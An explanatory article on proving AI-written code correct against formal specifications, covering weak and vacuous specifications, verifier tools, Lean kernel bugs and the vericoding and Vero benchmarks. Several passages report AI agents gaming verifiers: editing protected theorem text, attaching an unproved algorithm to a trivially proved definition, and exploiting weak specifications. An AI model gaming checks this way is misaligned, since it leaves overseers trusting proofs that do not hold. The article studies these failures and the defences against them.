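# Formal Specifications and AI-Written Code: Can Specifications Lead AI to Provably Correct Programs?

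## Specifications, proofs and what a proof checker establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input it may receive. A specification is a statement in a formal logic of what the program must do, precise enough for a computer to check a proof against it. Most programmers instead test a program on some inputs, compare the results with what they expected, and trust that it will behave as well on the inputs they never tried. A proof covers those inputs too, but for decades proofs took so much expert labour that few programs outside research projects had one.

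Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write much of the world's new code, and they can also write proofs that a computer checks. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a recent example. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, asked the company's Opus 5.5 model to formalise the code of one of Anthropic's own software kits. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes for real bugs. This does not establish that the rest of the code is correct, because a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and a person or a model has to write that specification. We therefore need to ask of any proved program who wrote its specification and how anyone knows that it describes what was wanted.

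### The Hoare triple

The usual notation for a claim about a program goes back to 1969, when C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P{Q}R. Textbooks have since moved the braces, and the common form is now

{P} C {Q}

where C is the program. Read aloud, it goes: "If P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards." P is the precondition, which is what the program may assume about its input. Q is the postcondition, which is what it must guarantee about its output.

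Hoare's example is division by repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, the program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. The equation holds before the loop starts, because q is 0 and r is x, and each pass through the loop preserves it, because r decreases by y and q increases by 1. A fact that every pass preserves is called a loop invariant. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y, which is the second part of the postcondition. The proof takes twelve lines in Hoare's paper and covers infinitely many inputs because it doesn't depend on particular values of x and y.

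Because of the words "and C finishes", the triple applies only to runs that end. If y is 0, Hoare's program subtracts 0 forever, and the triple is still true of it. Hoare pointed out that his rules gave no way to prove that a program stops. Several current tools require a separate proof that it does, using some quantity that shrinks at each step.

### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose a function receives a list of numbers, xs, and must return a sorted copy, ys. A first attempt at the postcondition is "ys is in order", meaning that no element is larger than the one after it. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no two elements out of order. The specification is too weak because it allows wrong results. A verifier (any tool that accepts or rejects the claim that a program meets its specification) would correctly accept a proof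 that this function meets the postcondition.

The obvious repair is to add that ys has the same members as xs. The tutorial for F*, a programming language built for proofs, starts from just this specification, and F*'s *Case Study* on sorting warns that it still has a hole. Given the list 3, 1, 3, a function may return 1, 3. Every number in the input appears in the output and the other way round, yet one of the threes has gone. The fix is to count: each number must occur in ys exactly as often as in xs, so that ys is a rearrangement, or permutation, of xs. A course text from Pomona College puts the finished specification in one line:

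∀ al, Permutation al (f al) ∧ sorted (f al)

For every list al, the output of f is a rearrangement of al, and it is in order. As a triple, with "true" as the precondition because any list will do:

{true} C {ys is in order, and ys is a rearrangement of xs}

Even this specification leaves out some requirements, such as speed. A function that tries every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one satisfies the specification, but on a list of twenty different numbers it might have to try more than two quintillion orderings. If speed matters, the specification has to include it.

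A specification can also be too strong, meaning that it rejects correct results. If someone writes "each element is smaller than the next" instead of "each element is no larger than the next", no rearrangement of 3, 1, 3 qualifies, so every correct sorting function fails. The mistake shows up because nobody can complete the proof, but the failure looks much like any other failed proof.

A specification is vacuous if nothing can satisfy its precondition. Suppose the sorting function's precondition requires the first element of xs to be both smaller and larger than the second. No input meets this condition, so every program satisfies the triple, including the empty-list function and a function that always returns the number 51. Any claim, even a false one, follows from contradictory assumptions. Certora's *Vacuity*, part of the documentation for a commercial verifier, gives a rule that requires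 x > y and y > x and then asserts "false". By default, the tool marks this rule as verified.

A specification can easily become contradictory by accident, which makes false statements provable. Dafny (2023), the project behind a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives the example of a search function specified to return a position strictly between a start and an end. A caller passes in 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between them, so the specification is contradictory, and Dafny then proves a false statement about what the search found. AI models can introduce the same error. Tolmach and Klaus take a case from a benchmark for autoformalisation, the automatic translation of plain language into a formal language. The sentence to translate deliberately made the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 45. The model declared x a natural number.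 No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption became impossible and the false claim became provable.

A computer can catch some of this. Dafny can warn when it completes a proof without using the statement it was supposed to prove, which is a sign of contradictory assumptions, and it can list lines of code that no proof depended on. The analysis adds around 30 per cent to checking time and may miss cases, since the underlying solver does not always report the smallest set of facts that a proof needs. The specification "ys is in order" would not trigger the warning because it contains no contradiction, even though it is not what anyone wants from a sorting function.

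### Three families of tools

Verifiers differ in who does the work and, which matters a good deal for AI, in what comes back when a check fails.

Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, are among the tools that rely on an SMT solver, an automatic solver for logical formulas. The programmer writes preconditions and postconditions next to the code. The tool turns them into formulas, and the solver checks whether any values could make them false. If none can, the program meets its specification. When the check fails, the tool typically reports a timeout or the location of a claim that the solver did not prove. Neither means that the claim is false. Verus' *SMT solving and automation* explains that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every such formula, and that the solver cannot in general invent loop invariants.

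Dafny can reject a correct program even when its specification is also correct. One example is a small program for whole-number square roots, which must return r such that r × r ≤ N < (r+1) × (r+1). It counts r upwards until the next square would exceed N. According to Dafny's description of dafny-annotator, a tool that uses language models to fill in missing hints, a rejection can mean that the specification is wrong, the program is wrong, or the solver needs a hint. Here the solver needs a one-line hint, the invariant r × r ≤ N. A guide from Dafny also warns that small changes to a program may change the solver's result between success, failure and timeout.

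In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the author writes the proof as a script of steps, and a small program inside the assistant, called the kernel, checks each one. This takes far more work than automated verification, but the author can state and prove almost anything that mathematics can express. When a proof fails, the assistant reports the step that did not work, or the remaining goals and the facts available at that point. This is more informative than "could not prove", but it does not reliably show whether the proof is one line short or cannot be completed.

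Model checkers don't need a written proof. They search a formal model, which is a mathematical description of a program or machine. TLC, the model checker for the specification language TLA+, visits every state that a finite version of the design can reach. If a state violates a rule that should always hold, TLC prints the shortest sequence of steps leading there, which an engineer can replay. TLC can check only finite versions, and these may have to be small. In *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, Lamport, Matthews and colleagues describe two projects on the Alpha processors, both on protocols that keep the processors' copies of shared memory consistent. For one chip, the largest version that TLC could feasibly check had three processors, two data values and one line of cache memory, which produced 12 million states. Working on a hand proof for the chip's predecessor, the team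 had found a bug that needed four processors and more than 15 messages to appear. They estimated that no model checker could have searched that far.

The same projects show that a formal specification can itself contain errors. On the later chip, the team found about 70 nontrivial errors in the specification and five in the design or implementation. Most of the 70 arose when an engineer with a few hours of instruction in TLA+ translated the informal English description in 1998.

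### What the checker takes for granted

Every proof assumes that some things are correct without proving them, such as the compiler, the runtime, the model of the hardware and the proof checker. Together they form the trusted base. Hoare acknowledged in 1969 that his proofs held only if the implementation of the language obeyed the axioms. He hoped that people would one day prove compilers and circuits correct as well, so that only the reliability of the electronics would remain in question.

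Among proof assistants, Lean has the most explicit advice on what a checked proof establishes. According to its reference manual, acceptance by the kernel establishes that a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports, but not that the theorem is the one somebody intended. A file can also prove less than it seems to, because the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof and an author may declare new axioms at will. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. The manual recommends further checks for proofs from untrusted sources, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. A trusted person writes down the statement to prove, without a proof, and the tool comparator then checks that the submitted file proves exactly this statement using only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, comparator also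 runs several independently written kernels. Users must still trust the logic, the tool and its sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement, and assume that the kernels have no bug in common.

In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week, each of which allowed a proof of any statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol; according to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026, comparator was not vulnerable to it. The other bug was worse. It worked even against comparator, according to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar had published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance and which contained no "sorry". Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", and the developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to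 their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. One of the external kernels did not share this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. An honest author would be very unlikely to write such contrived proofs by accident, but an AI system under pressure to get a proof accepted is more of a concern.

In practice, more trouble has come from the other parts of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that run across many computers, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers and others returned wrong results to clients. The bugs resulted from a wide range of violated assumptions, according to the abstract that Jones (2017) passed on to a mailing list in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Faria (2017), replying under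 the same title, added a passage that located the bugs in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the outside. The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols themselves after more than eight months of looking.

A proof closes the gap between a program and its specification, provided the trusted base is sound. It does not close the gap between the specification and the world, which includes what people wanted, how the network behaves and what the rest of the machine does. The empty-list function fully meets its specification, "ys is in order", but that specification is not faithful, meaning that it does not express what the person who made the request meant. Someone can notice this only by comparing the specification with the purpose of sorting. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI-written specifications are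 faithful.

When an AI describes existing code in a formal language and then proves things about the description, the description may also fail to match the code. Tolmach and Klaus report a formal model of ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, in which an AI had stored incoming votes as a set, so old votes remained. The real code keeps a table, where a new vote overwrites the old one. A proof about the set would be valid but would not apply to the real code.

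### What a proof cost before AI

The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has full control over the machine. In 2009, its developers finished proving that its C code meets its specification. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in Isabelle. Kleppmann (2025), who forecasts in *Prediction* that AI will bring verification into the mainstream, calculates that the proof took 23 lines and half a person-day for each line of code.

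*Proof Statistics*, a page by the kernel's developers at Trustworthy Systems, reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the lines, leaving out the code that starts the kernel, so the ratio of proof to code is closer to 27 to 1. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and programming. Much of that time went into new tools and libraries, and the team thought it could do the job again in under ten person-years. By 2015 the proofs had grown to around 500,000 lines. Testing and early use found 16 bugs in the C code, and verification then found another 144.

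The top-level specification took comparatively little effort, about four person-months. In the first stage of the proof, the team made some 300 changes to it and 200 more to a detailed version beneath it. About half of these changes were due to bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. The twenty person-years of close reading by experts also served as a very thorough review of the specification. If a machine writes the proof, that review happens only if somebody arranges it.

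### Generate, check, repair

Nearly every attempt to have AI write proved code uses some version of the same loop:

1. A person supplies a specification, or a model drafts one from a request in plain language.
2. The model generates a program, along with a proof or the hints that the solver needs.
3. The verifier checks the result. If it accepts, the loop ends.
4. If it rejects, the model receives its own failed attempt together with whatever the verifier returned: an error location, an open goal, a sequence of steps that leads to a fault.
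5. The model repairs the attempt and the check runs again, until the verifier accepts or the budget runs out.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.3, that probability is about 0.83 for five attempts and 0.97 for ten. The verifier picks out the success, so no person has to read the failures.

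Real attempts are not independent in this way. Tasks differ in difficulty, so *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a study of repeated sampling from language models, applies the formula to each problem with its own p and then averages the results. This can change the result a great deal. If the model has a 0.6 chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, its average is still 0.3, but five attempts solve only 49 per cent of the tasks, and more attempts can never solve over 50 per cent. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes the general point that using the average difficulty, when difficulty actually varies, makes forecasts for repeated attempts too optimistic. Attempts on a single task also tend to repeat the same mistakes. A model that overlooks an invariant once is likely to overlook it again, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that such correlation keeps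 the true success rate below what the simple formula gives.

How slowly the failure rate falls with repeated attempts depends on the hardest tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when enough tasks have success rates close to zero, the failure rate falls only as a power of the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.3 chance of success, two more attempts are enough to halve the failure rate. Under a power law with exponent one half, halving it requires four times as many total attempts. An attempt that starts from a useful error message is more likely to succeed than one made without feedback, so the formula for independent attempts does not describe that case either. The benefit depends on the message, and one such as "Postcondition not satisfied" gives a model little help.

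The p in the formula is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, which is the chance that the program is correct only if the specification is right. If the specification requires only that ys is in order, more attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts some program, possibly one that always returns an empty list. If it requires ys to be a rearrangement of the input with each element smaller than the next, p is zero because no program can do this for a list with repeated elements, so more attempts don't help.

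A specification can affect an AI's output in several ways, and a mistake in it does different damage in each. In the prompt, it is just more text for the model to read, and the model may even get around a bad clause by inferring the purpose from the function's name. A verifier can also use the specification to filter the output, in which case a mistake lets wrong programs through or rejects correct ones. The dafny-annotator tool filters this way: a model proposes five hints, and the tool tries each one at every place in the program where the syntax allows it, keeps the first that Dafny can prove, and repeats for up to five rounds. The specification can also be a source of error messages, and a mistake then steers the repairs towards the wrong program.

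A verifier's verdict can also serve as a reward in training, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A loophole can then affect more than one program, because the model may learn to look for loopholes. Tolmach and Klaus observe that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Fixing the statement in advance, as comparator does, prevents this, but the agent can still satisfy the letter of the specification without doing the intended task, which is called specification hacking. For example, if the statement requires only that the output list be in order, a program that always returns an empty list earns the full reward.

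## The vericoding benchmark: code and proof from a given specification

In vericoding, a model is given a fixed specification and must write a program and prove that it meets the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use the term in contrast to vibe coding, where someone describes a program in plain language and accepts the AI's code with little or no review. Their benchmark, released in September 2025, has 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. The two earlier vericoding benchmarks they list had 161 and 189 tasks.

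### Where the specifications came from

Formal specifications are scarce, so the team gathered most of theirs from other projects. Some came from existing verification benchmarks, such as DafnyBench, the Rust collection VerifiedCogen, and two Lean sets called Verina and CLEVER. Others needed autoformalisation because they began as Python exercises, from the collections APPS and HumanEval, or as documentation for the numerical library NumPy. The team wrote one set, BigNum, from scratch, with simplified versions of 13 functions for the very-large-number arithmetic that cryptography depends on. Where a source included code and proofs, the team deleted them and left holes for a model to fill.

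Of the 12,504 specifications, 6,174 are new. Many of these are translations that a language model made from one of the three languages into another. The model was given the verifier's errors so that it could repair them. A model then compared each translation with its source to check for cheats, such as a postcondition replaced by "true", which any program satisfies. After compiling, formatting and quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained for the experiments.

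The tasks are less varied than these totals suggest. Over 96 per cent of the BigNum tasks in each language are near-duplicates, because the team made 62 tasks from 13 functions by varying the helper functions provided with each. Another 4,006 of the Lean tasks come from FVAPPS, a Lean version of APPS. Bursuc and colleagues report those results separately because the specifications in FVAPPS are weak.

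### One task, from prompt to verdict

The first BigNum task is to add two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first, so [1, 1] stands for 3 and [0, 0, 1] for 4. The file defines a valid list as one that contains only 0s and 1s. It also defines a function, str2int, that gives a list's value: an empty list is worth 0, and any other list is worth its first digit plus twice the value of the rest. As a triple, the specification is

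{v1 and v2 are valid} result := add(v1, v2) {result is valid, and str2int(result) = str2int(v1) + str2int(v2)}

The model receives this in formal notation, with no English description. The Dafny file has two holes, one for the body of "add" and one for any helper functions and lemmas (small theorems that support the main proof). The proof consists mostly of loop invariants and assertions inside the code. The Lean file has a third hole for a separate proof script. The model returns one piece of text per hole, and a program inserts these into the original file, searches them for forbidden shortcuts and runs the verifier. The task counts as solved if both checks pass. If not, the model receives the error messages, the original file and its failed version. It has five attempts in all, or ten on BigNum, and it may change the program as well as the proof between attempts.

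The specification accepts answers padded with zeros, since the list [0, 0, 1, 0] is also worth 4. A program could also pass by converting both lists to ordinary whole numbers, adding those and converting the sum back, which is not what someone testing digit-by-digit arithmetic wants. The Dafny version prevents this by marking str2int as "ghost", meaning that proofs may use the function but running code may not. The Lean version has no such marking. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) prints an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 at a closely related Lean task, in which the program does this conversion.

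Bursuc and colleagues ran nine off-the-shelf models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 55,397 runs cost about $25,000.

### Passing the verifier without a real proof

The crudest way to pass is to leave a hole unfilled, by writing "sorry" in Lean or assuming "false" in Dafny or Verus. The benchmark's script rejects both, along with new axioms and Lean markers that hand a definition over to outside code. Lean prompts do allow "sorry" in early attempts, so that the model can see which errors remain elsewhere, but not in the final answer. A model cannot weaken the specification, because the script takes only the text for the holes. The team also foresaw that a model could open a comment in one hole and close it in a later one, so that the verifier ignores the specification in between, but no model tried this.

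Agents that edit files directly have more ways to cheat. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on CLEVER and found that one of them, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, often changed text it was supposed to leave alone, sometimes adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes, until the researchers added a check that restored the original text.

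A search for forbidden words also misses any trick its designers did not anticipate. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whole code repositories in Lean, uses stricter checks. Its grader copies the agent's own text into a fresh repository and has Lean list the axioms behind every theorem. These checks led it to reject 368 results, most of which relied on a command that makes Lean's compiler work out whether a claim is true, without a proof that the kernel can check. One such claim, about the 58 characters of an encoding alphabet, was true, but accepting it requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel.

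Other tricks need no extra axiom. An agent could redefine "less than" for decimal numbers so that it always holds, and give this definition priority over the standard one. Every specification that requires one decimal number to be less than another would then be trivially true, including those the agent never edited.

While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues found a subtler case in a task about shortest paths through a network. The agent defined its function as "whichever number satisfies the specification, if there is one". This definition makes the correctness proof trivial, but a computer cannot run it, so the agent attached a real shortest-path algorithm for the compiler to use instead. The program's output matched that of the reference code on 20,440 generated networks, but the proof did not apply to the algorithm that ran. A stronger specification would not have helped, because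 the definition would satisfy any specification that can be satisfied. The grader now rejects the Lean feature that allows this substitution.

### Flawed specifications in the set

None of these checks can repair a bad specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had poor translations. The team points out that these are still valid vericoding tasks, just not the ones originally intended. Counting them is reasonable for measuring proof skill, but some "solved" programs do not do what the original exercise required. The sample contains at most 125 answers, and because all of them are successes, it cannot show how many specifications are too strong for any program to meet.

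One weak specification, for convolution (an operation that combines two lists of numbers), requires only that the result have the right length, so a list of zeros would pass. In another task, the Dafny source left out the bodies of several functions that read the input. The translating model filled these gaps in the Verus version with placeholders. One function always returns the word "dummy", and the test for valid input accepts every input.

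The empty list of the previous section also turns up here. A CLEVER task asks for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and its specification is

(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1) ∧ result is sorted

The author presumably meant to require separately that the result has the same members as the input l and that each occurs once. But the specification puts the count condition on the right-hand side of the "if and only if". If the result is empty, "x is in the result" is false for every x, and so is "x occurs exactly once in the result", which makes the right-hand side false too. The equivalence therefore holds for any input, and a model submitted a program that always returns the empty list, with a valid proof. The same file contains a commented-out test that this program would fail.

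Humans wrote CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of them were arguably wrong. They sent every finding to CLEVER's developers, who accepted them all. In 48 of the 80, the problem was a mistake in writing Lean, such as "P and Q" where the specification needed "if P, then Q", or operators that grouped in an unintended order. The vericoding benchmark took its 161 Lean tasks based on HumanEval from CLEVER, so many of these errors probably affect its results too.

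### The results of 2025

The best-known results are 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 in Verus and 27 in Lean. Each is the share of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved, so a single model would have solved fewer. The lower rows of the table show the same measure for some of the sources.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
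| At least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| VerifiedCogen tasks | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| Verina tasks | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| HumanEval tasks | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| NumPy Triple tasks | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| BigNum tasks | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

The Lean column leaves out FVAPPS, where the nine models together solved 41.8 per cent.

Bursuc and colleagues also tested an easier task on the 782 original DafnyBench programs, where the code already exists and the model only adds the hints that Dafny needs to verify it. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 68 per cent in June 2024, and the best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89 per cent, a large gain for one year. The paper reports a rise from 68 to 96 per cent, but the higher figure combines the results of several models, so the single-model comparison is fairer.

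A specification's length was a poor predictor of how hard the task was. Models failed more often when their solutions were long. They wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs.

### Why Dafny came first

Some of the gap comes from the languages themselves. Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit, as in mathematics, but numbers in a running Rust program can overflow, so a Verus proof has to rule that out. Verus also separates the types used in specifications from those used in running code, and models often confuse them. It is newer than Dafny and has fewer examples for models to learn from. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models have trained mainly on Lean's mathematics and much less on its proofs about programs. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that gives matching tasks in all three languages, describes a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus, where the model mainly has to get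 the annotations right, and a "search barrier" in Lean, where it has to find the proof steps.

The models in this experiment also received feedback less often than people who write Lean proofs, who see the remaining goals change after every step. The models received Lean's response at most five times per task, or ten on BigNum.

The rest of the gap may have little to do with the languages, because the three sets contain different tasks and different specifications for the same task. A quarter of the Lean tasks included in the 27 per cent figure come from NumPy Triple, where the specifications use a Lean feature so new that models had little exposure to it. Without those tasks, the Lean figure would be 33 per cent. For HumanEval, the Lean specifications come from CLEVER, while a model produced the Dafny ones by translating Python exercises.

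Some Dafny specifications also contain the answer. One task from APPS asks how many multiples of k lie between a and b. Its postcondition requires the result to equal a function that the file already defines as ⌊b/k⌋ − ⌊(a−1)/k⌋, so the program only has to compute that formula. Among the Verus tasks derived from DafnyBench, 150 of 440 files mix up the two kinds of types.

VerifiedCogen allows a closer comparison because it has the same 172 tasks in each language. Dafny still leads there, followed by Verus and Lean. The order therefore probably holds for these models and this set-up, but the gaps between the three headline figures do not measure how hard the languages are.

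### The specification as a prompt

In vericoding, the specification also serves as the model's instructions. Bursuc and colleagues tested whether adding a plain-language description of each task to the prompt would help, using the Verina tasks in Dafny and Verus. The share of tasks solved by at least one model fell from 87.3 to 86.6 per cent in Dafny and from 46.8 to 37.8 per cent in Verus. A few models improved, but GPT-5's success rate in Dafny fell from 76.4 to 68.8 per cent. The team found no statistically significant improvement and did not extend the test to the other tasks.

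A likely reason is that the description helps a model write the code, which was already the easy part, but contains little that would help it find a loop invariant for the proof. *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 946 programming-contest problems in Rust from May 2026, measured the steps separately. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) quotes its original results for GPT-5.5, which wrote correct code from a description in 92.18 per cent of cases. When GPT-5.5 was given both the specification and correct code, it got Verus to accept them in 13.95 per cent of cases.

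No model worked from the description alone, so the experiment does not show that a formal specification is a better prompt than plain language. Scoring also depended only on whether the verifier accepted the answer. When a specification was too weak, a model that used the description to write the program people wanted got no extra credit and may have faced a harder proof.

A wrong specification can lead a model to write the wrong program. Sosso and colleagues had their agents write and prove code against CLEVER's reference specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 34 of the entries that the audit had marked as flawed, GPT-5.4 on 33 and Kimi on 24. Errors that weaken the specification are especially easy to miss when trying to prove code against it. Claude completed proofs for 13 of the 17 entries with such errors, compared with 21 of the other 64 flawed entries. Comparing the reference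 with a second specification, written from the description independently of the reference, exposed far more errors than trying to prove code did.

### Scores in 2026

By May 2026 an AI agent could solve nearly all of the benchmark's better Lean tasks, according to Yao's master's thesis at MIT. Yao selected 423 tasks from BigNum, VerifiedCogen and Verina and excluded the rest because their specifications came from autoformalisation, translated Python or, in part, code collected on GitHub. Yao's supervisor, Max Tegmark, co-authored the benchmark and uses such results in a proposal to deploy provably correct programs instead of neural networks.

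In nearly the original set-up, with five attempts and step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5 per cent the year before. Yao then let the model reason, keep its earlier attempts in view and search Lean's mathematical library for useful theorems. With ten calls to the model per task, each of which could be a search or an attempt, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3 per cent. With 50 calls it solved 95.0 per cent, and Yao considers the benchmark effectively saturated. The low Lean scores of 2025 therefore depended heavily on how the models were run. A larger budget helped weaker models much less, with GPT-5.4-mini reaching 57.0 per cent.

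On BigNum, GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of the 62 tasks after 20 calls and 42 after 30. Yao suggests that the agent may keep using its first strategy for many turns before it tries a better one. A model's low score with few calls can therefore be a poor predictor of its score with more.

These BigNum results carry a caveat, because 49 of the 62 Lean files contain a definition left as "sorry" in the part that models cannot edit. *Vero*'s axiom check would reject any proof that depends on such a definition.

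CLEVER is more demanding, because the model must also write a specification from a description and prove it equivalent to the reference. The best systems in the original evaluation completed 1 of 161 tasks, with ten minutes for each. Sosso and colleagues allowed newer agents an hour per proof or other step, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59. Faults in the benchmark account for many of the remaining failures. Two tasks depended on conjectures that were then open, one of them about the Collatz sequence. GPT-5.4 wrote code and proved it correct for 72 of the 78 entries where the reference was sound and the task feasible.

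The first scores were very low on the version of VeriContest in which the model writes everything. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cites 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.5 on the problems from the website LeetCode, and 1.88 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, which had a single attempt at each. Yao's results show that such figures can change greatly when a model has tools and more time.

### Whole repositories

Real software consists of many functions that depend on one another. Most earlier benchmarks of such software supply the code and require only proofs. For example, VeriSoftBench, one of the test sets in *VeriBase* (2026), has 500 statements to prove about existing Lean repositories. In *Vero*, the agent writes both the code and the proofs. Its 43 repositories are based on real projects, from Python libraries to verified systems software, and contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications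 to meet.

In August 2026 Ye and colleagues gave each agent 90 minutes per repository. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, met 87.3 per cent of all the specifications but completed only 27 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. The team counts only complete repositories as solved, because a specification may be unproved due to a bug in the code, not just a missing proof. In the successful runs, the agents built collections of lemmas and reused them across many specifications.

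In one repository, which models a piggy bank run as a program on a blockchain, every agent proved the same 17 of the 23 specifications and failed to prove the other six. Each of the 17 covers a single action. One of them, for example, states that nobody can insert a negative amount. The other six cover every state that the system can reach after any series of actions, so to prove them an agent has to find an invariant that every action preserves.

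Agents also choose programs that are easy to prove. In five cases, agents replaced the reference algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. They then proved all 250 specifications involved, compared with 201 using the original algorithms. This was allowed because the specifications did not mention speed. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) sets the opposite task for Verina's functions. The agent must find a faster version of each function and prove that it gives the same result as the original on every valid input, so the original program serves as the specification.

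*Vero* also lets agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, that several specifications contradict one another, or that the reference code breaks one of them. While Ye and colleagues were building the benchmark, such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This works only for errors that logic alone can reveal. A specification that requires only that the result have the right length may be too weak, but a program can satisfy it, so people still had to read all 2,705 specifications and compare them with what the software was meant to do.

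## Verified vibe coding: from a plain-language request to proved code

Most people who ask an AI for a program have no formal specification to give it. In verified vibe coding, they start from a request in plain language and end with code proved against a specification, which the AI usually drafts. In December 2025, Kleppmann made a mainly economic case for this approach. For most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would rule them out, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Cheap AI-written proofs would change that balance. They would also replace human review of AI-written code, and Kleppmann trusts a proof more than such a review. Language models suit this work because an invented proof does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Developers could then ignore the code, as they now ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

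The comparison with a compiler is imperfect because a compiler starts from a program in a language with defined rules, whereas a request in English can have several meanings. Kleppmann accepts that writing the right specification would become the hard part. He expects AI to help by translating between formal and plain language, and thinks the risk of losing meaning in translation is manageable.

### Prompts as requirements

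Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, is more cautious about this step. He regards prompting as a form of requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system must do, and ranks it among the hardest parts of building software. Written requirements are usually incomplete and sometimes slightly wrong, but programmers compensate with common sense. A tool that generates code directly from the requirements may reproduce their mistakes.

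Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A model can write a specification for either reading and prove that a program meets it, but only the user knows which reading is right.

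Meyer still wants proofs, because a system can be unreliable even when each of its modules is almost certain to be correct. He borrows a calculation from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. If each of N modules is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole system is correct with probability p^N. With p at 99.9 per cent, that is about 37 per cent for 1,000 modules and under 1 per cent for 5,000. The same calculation applies to specifications if an AI drafts one for each module. Meyer proposes "vibe-contracting", in which people and AI develop the specification and the code together in small steps and run a proof tool after each one. He warns that the AI can hallucinate in the specification as well as in the code.

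### Clover: three texts that must agree

An early attempt to automate the whole process dates from 2023. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Clover*, start with three texts about a function: its code, a plain-language description, and formal annotations, meaning its precondition and postconditions. For a function that returns the largest number in an array, the precondition is that the array is not empty. The postconditions are that the result occurs in the array and that no element is larger. Clover then runs six checks, most of which try to rebuild one text from another:

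1. Dafny proves that the code meets the annotations.
2. GPT-4 writes new code from the annotations alone, and Clover compares its output with that of the original on five inputs. This can expose annotations that are too weak to determine the result.
3. GPT-4 writes new annotations from the description, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the originals.
4. GPT-4 writes a new description from the annotations, and a separate call to GPT-4 judges whether it matches the original.
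5. GPT-4 writes new code from the description, and Clover again compares outputs on the five inputs.
6. GPT-4 writes a new description from the code, and a separate call compares it with the original.

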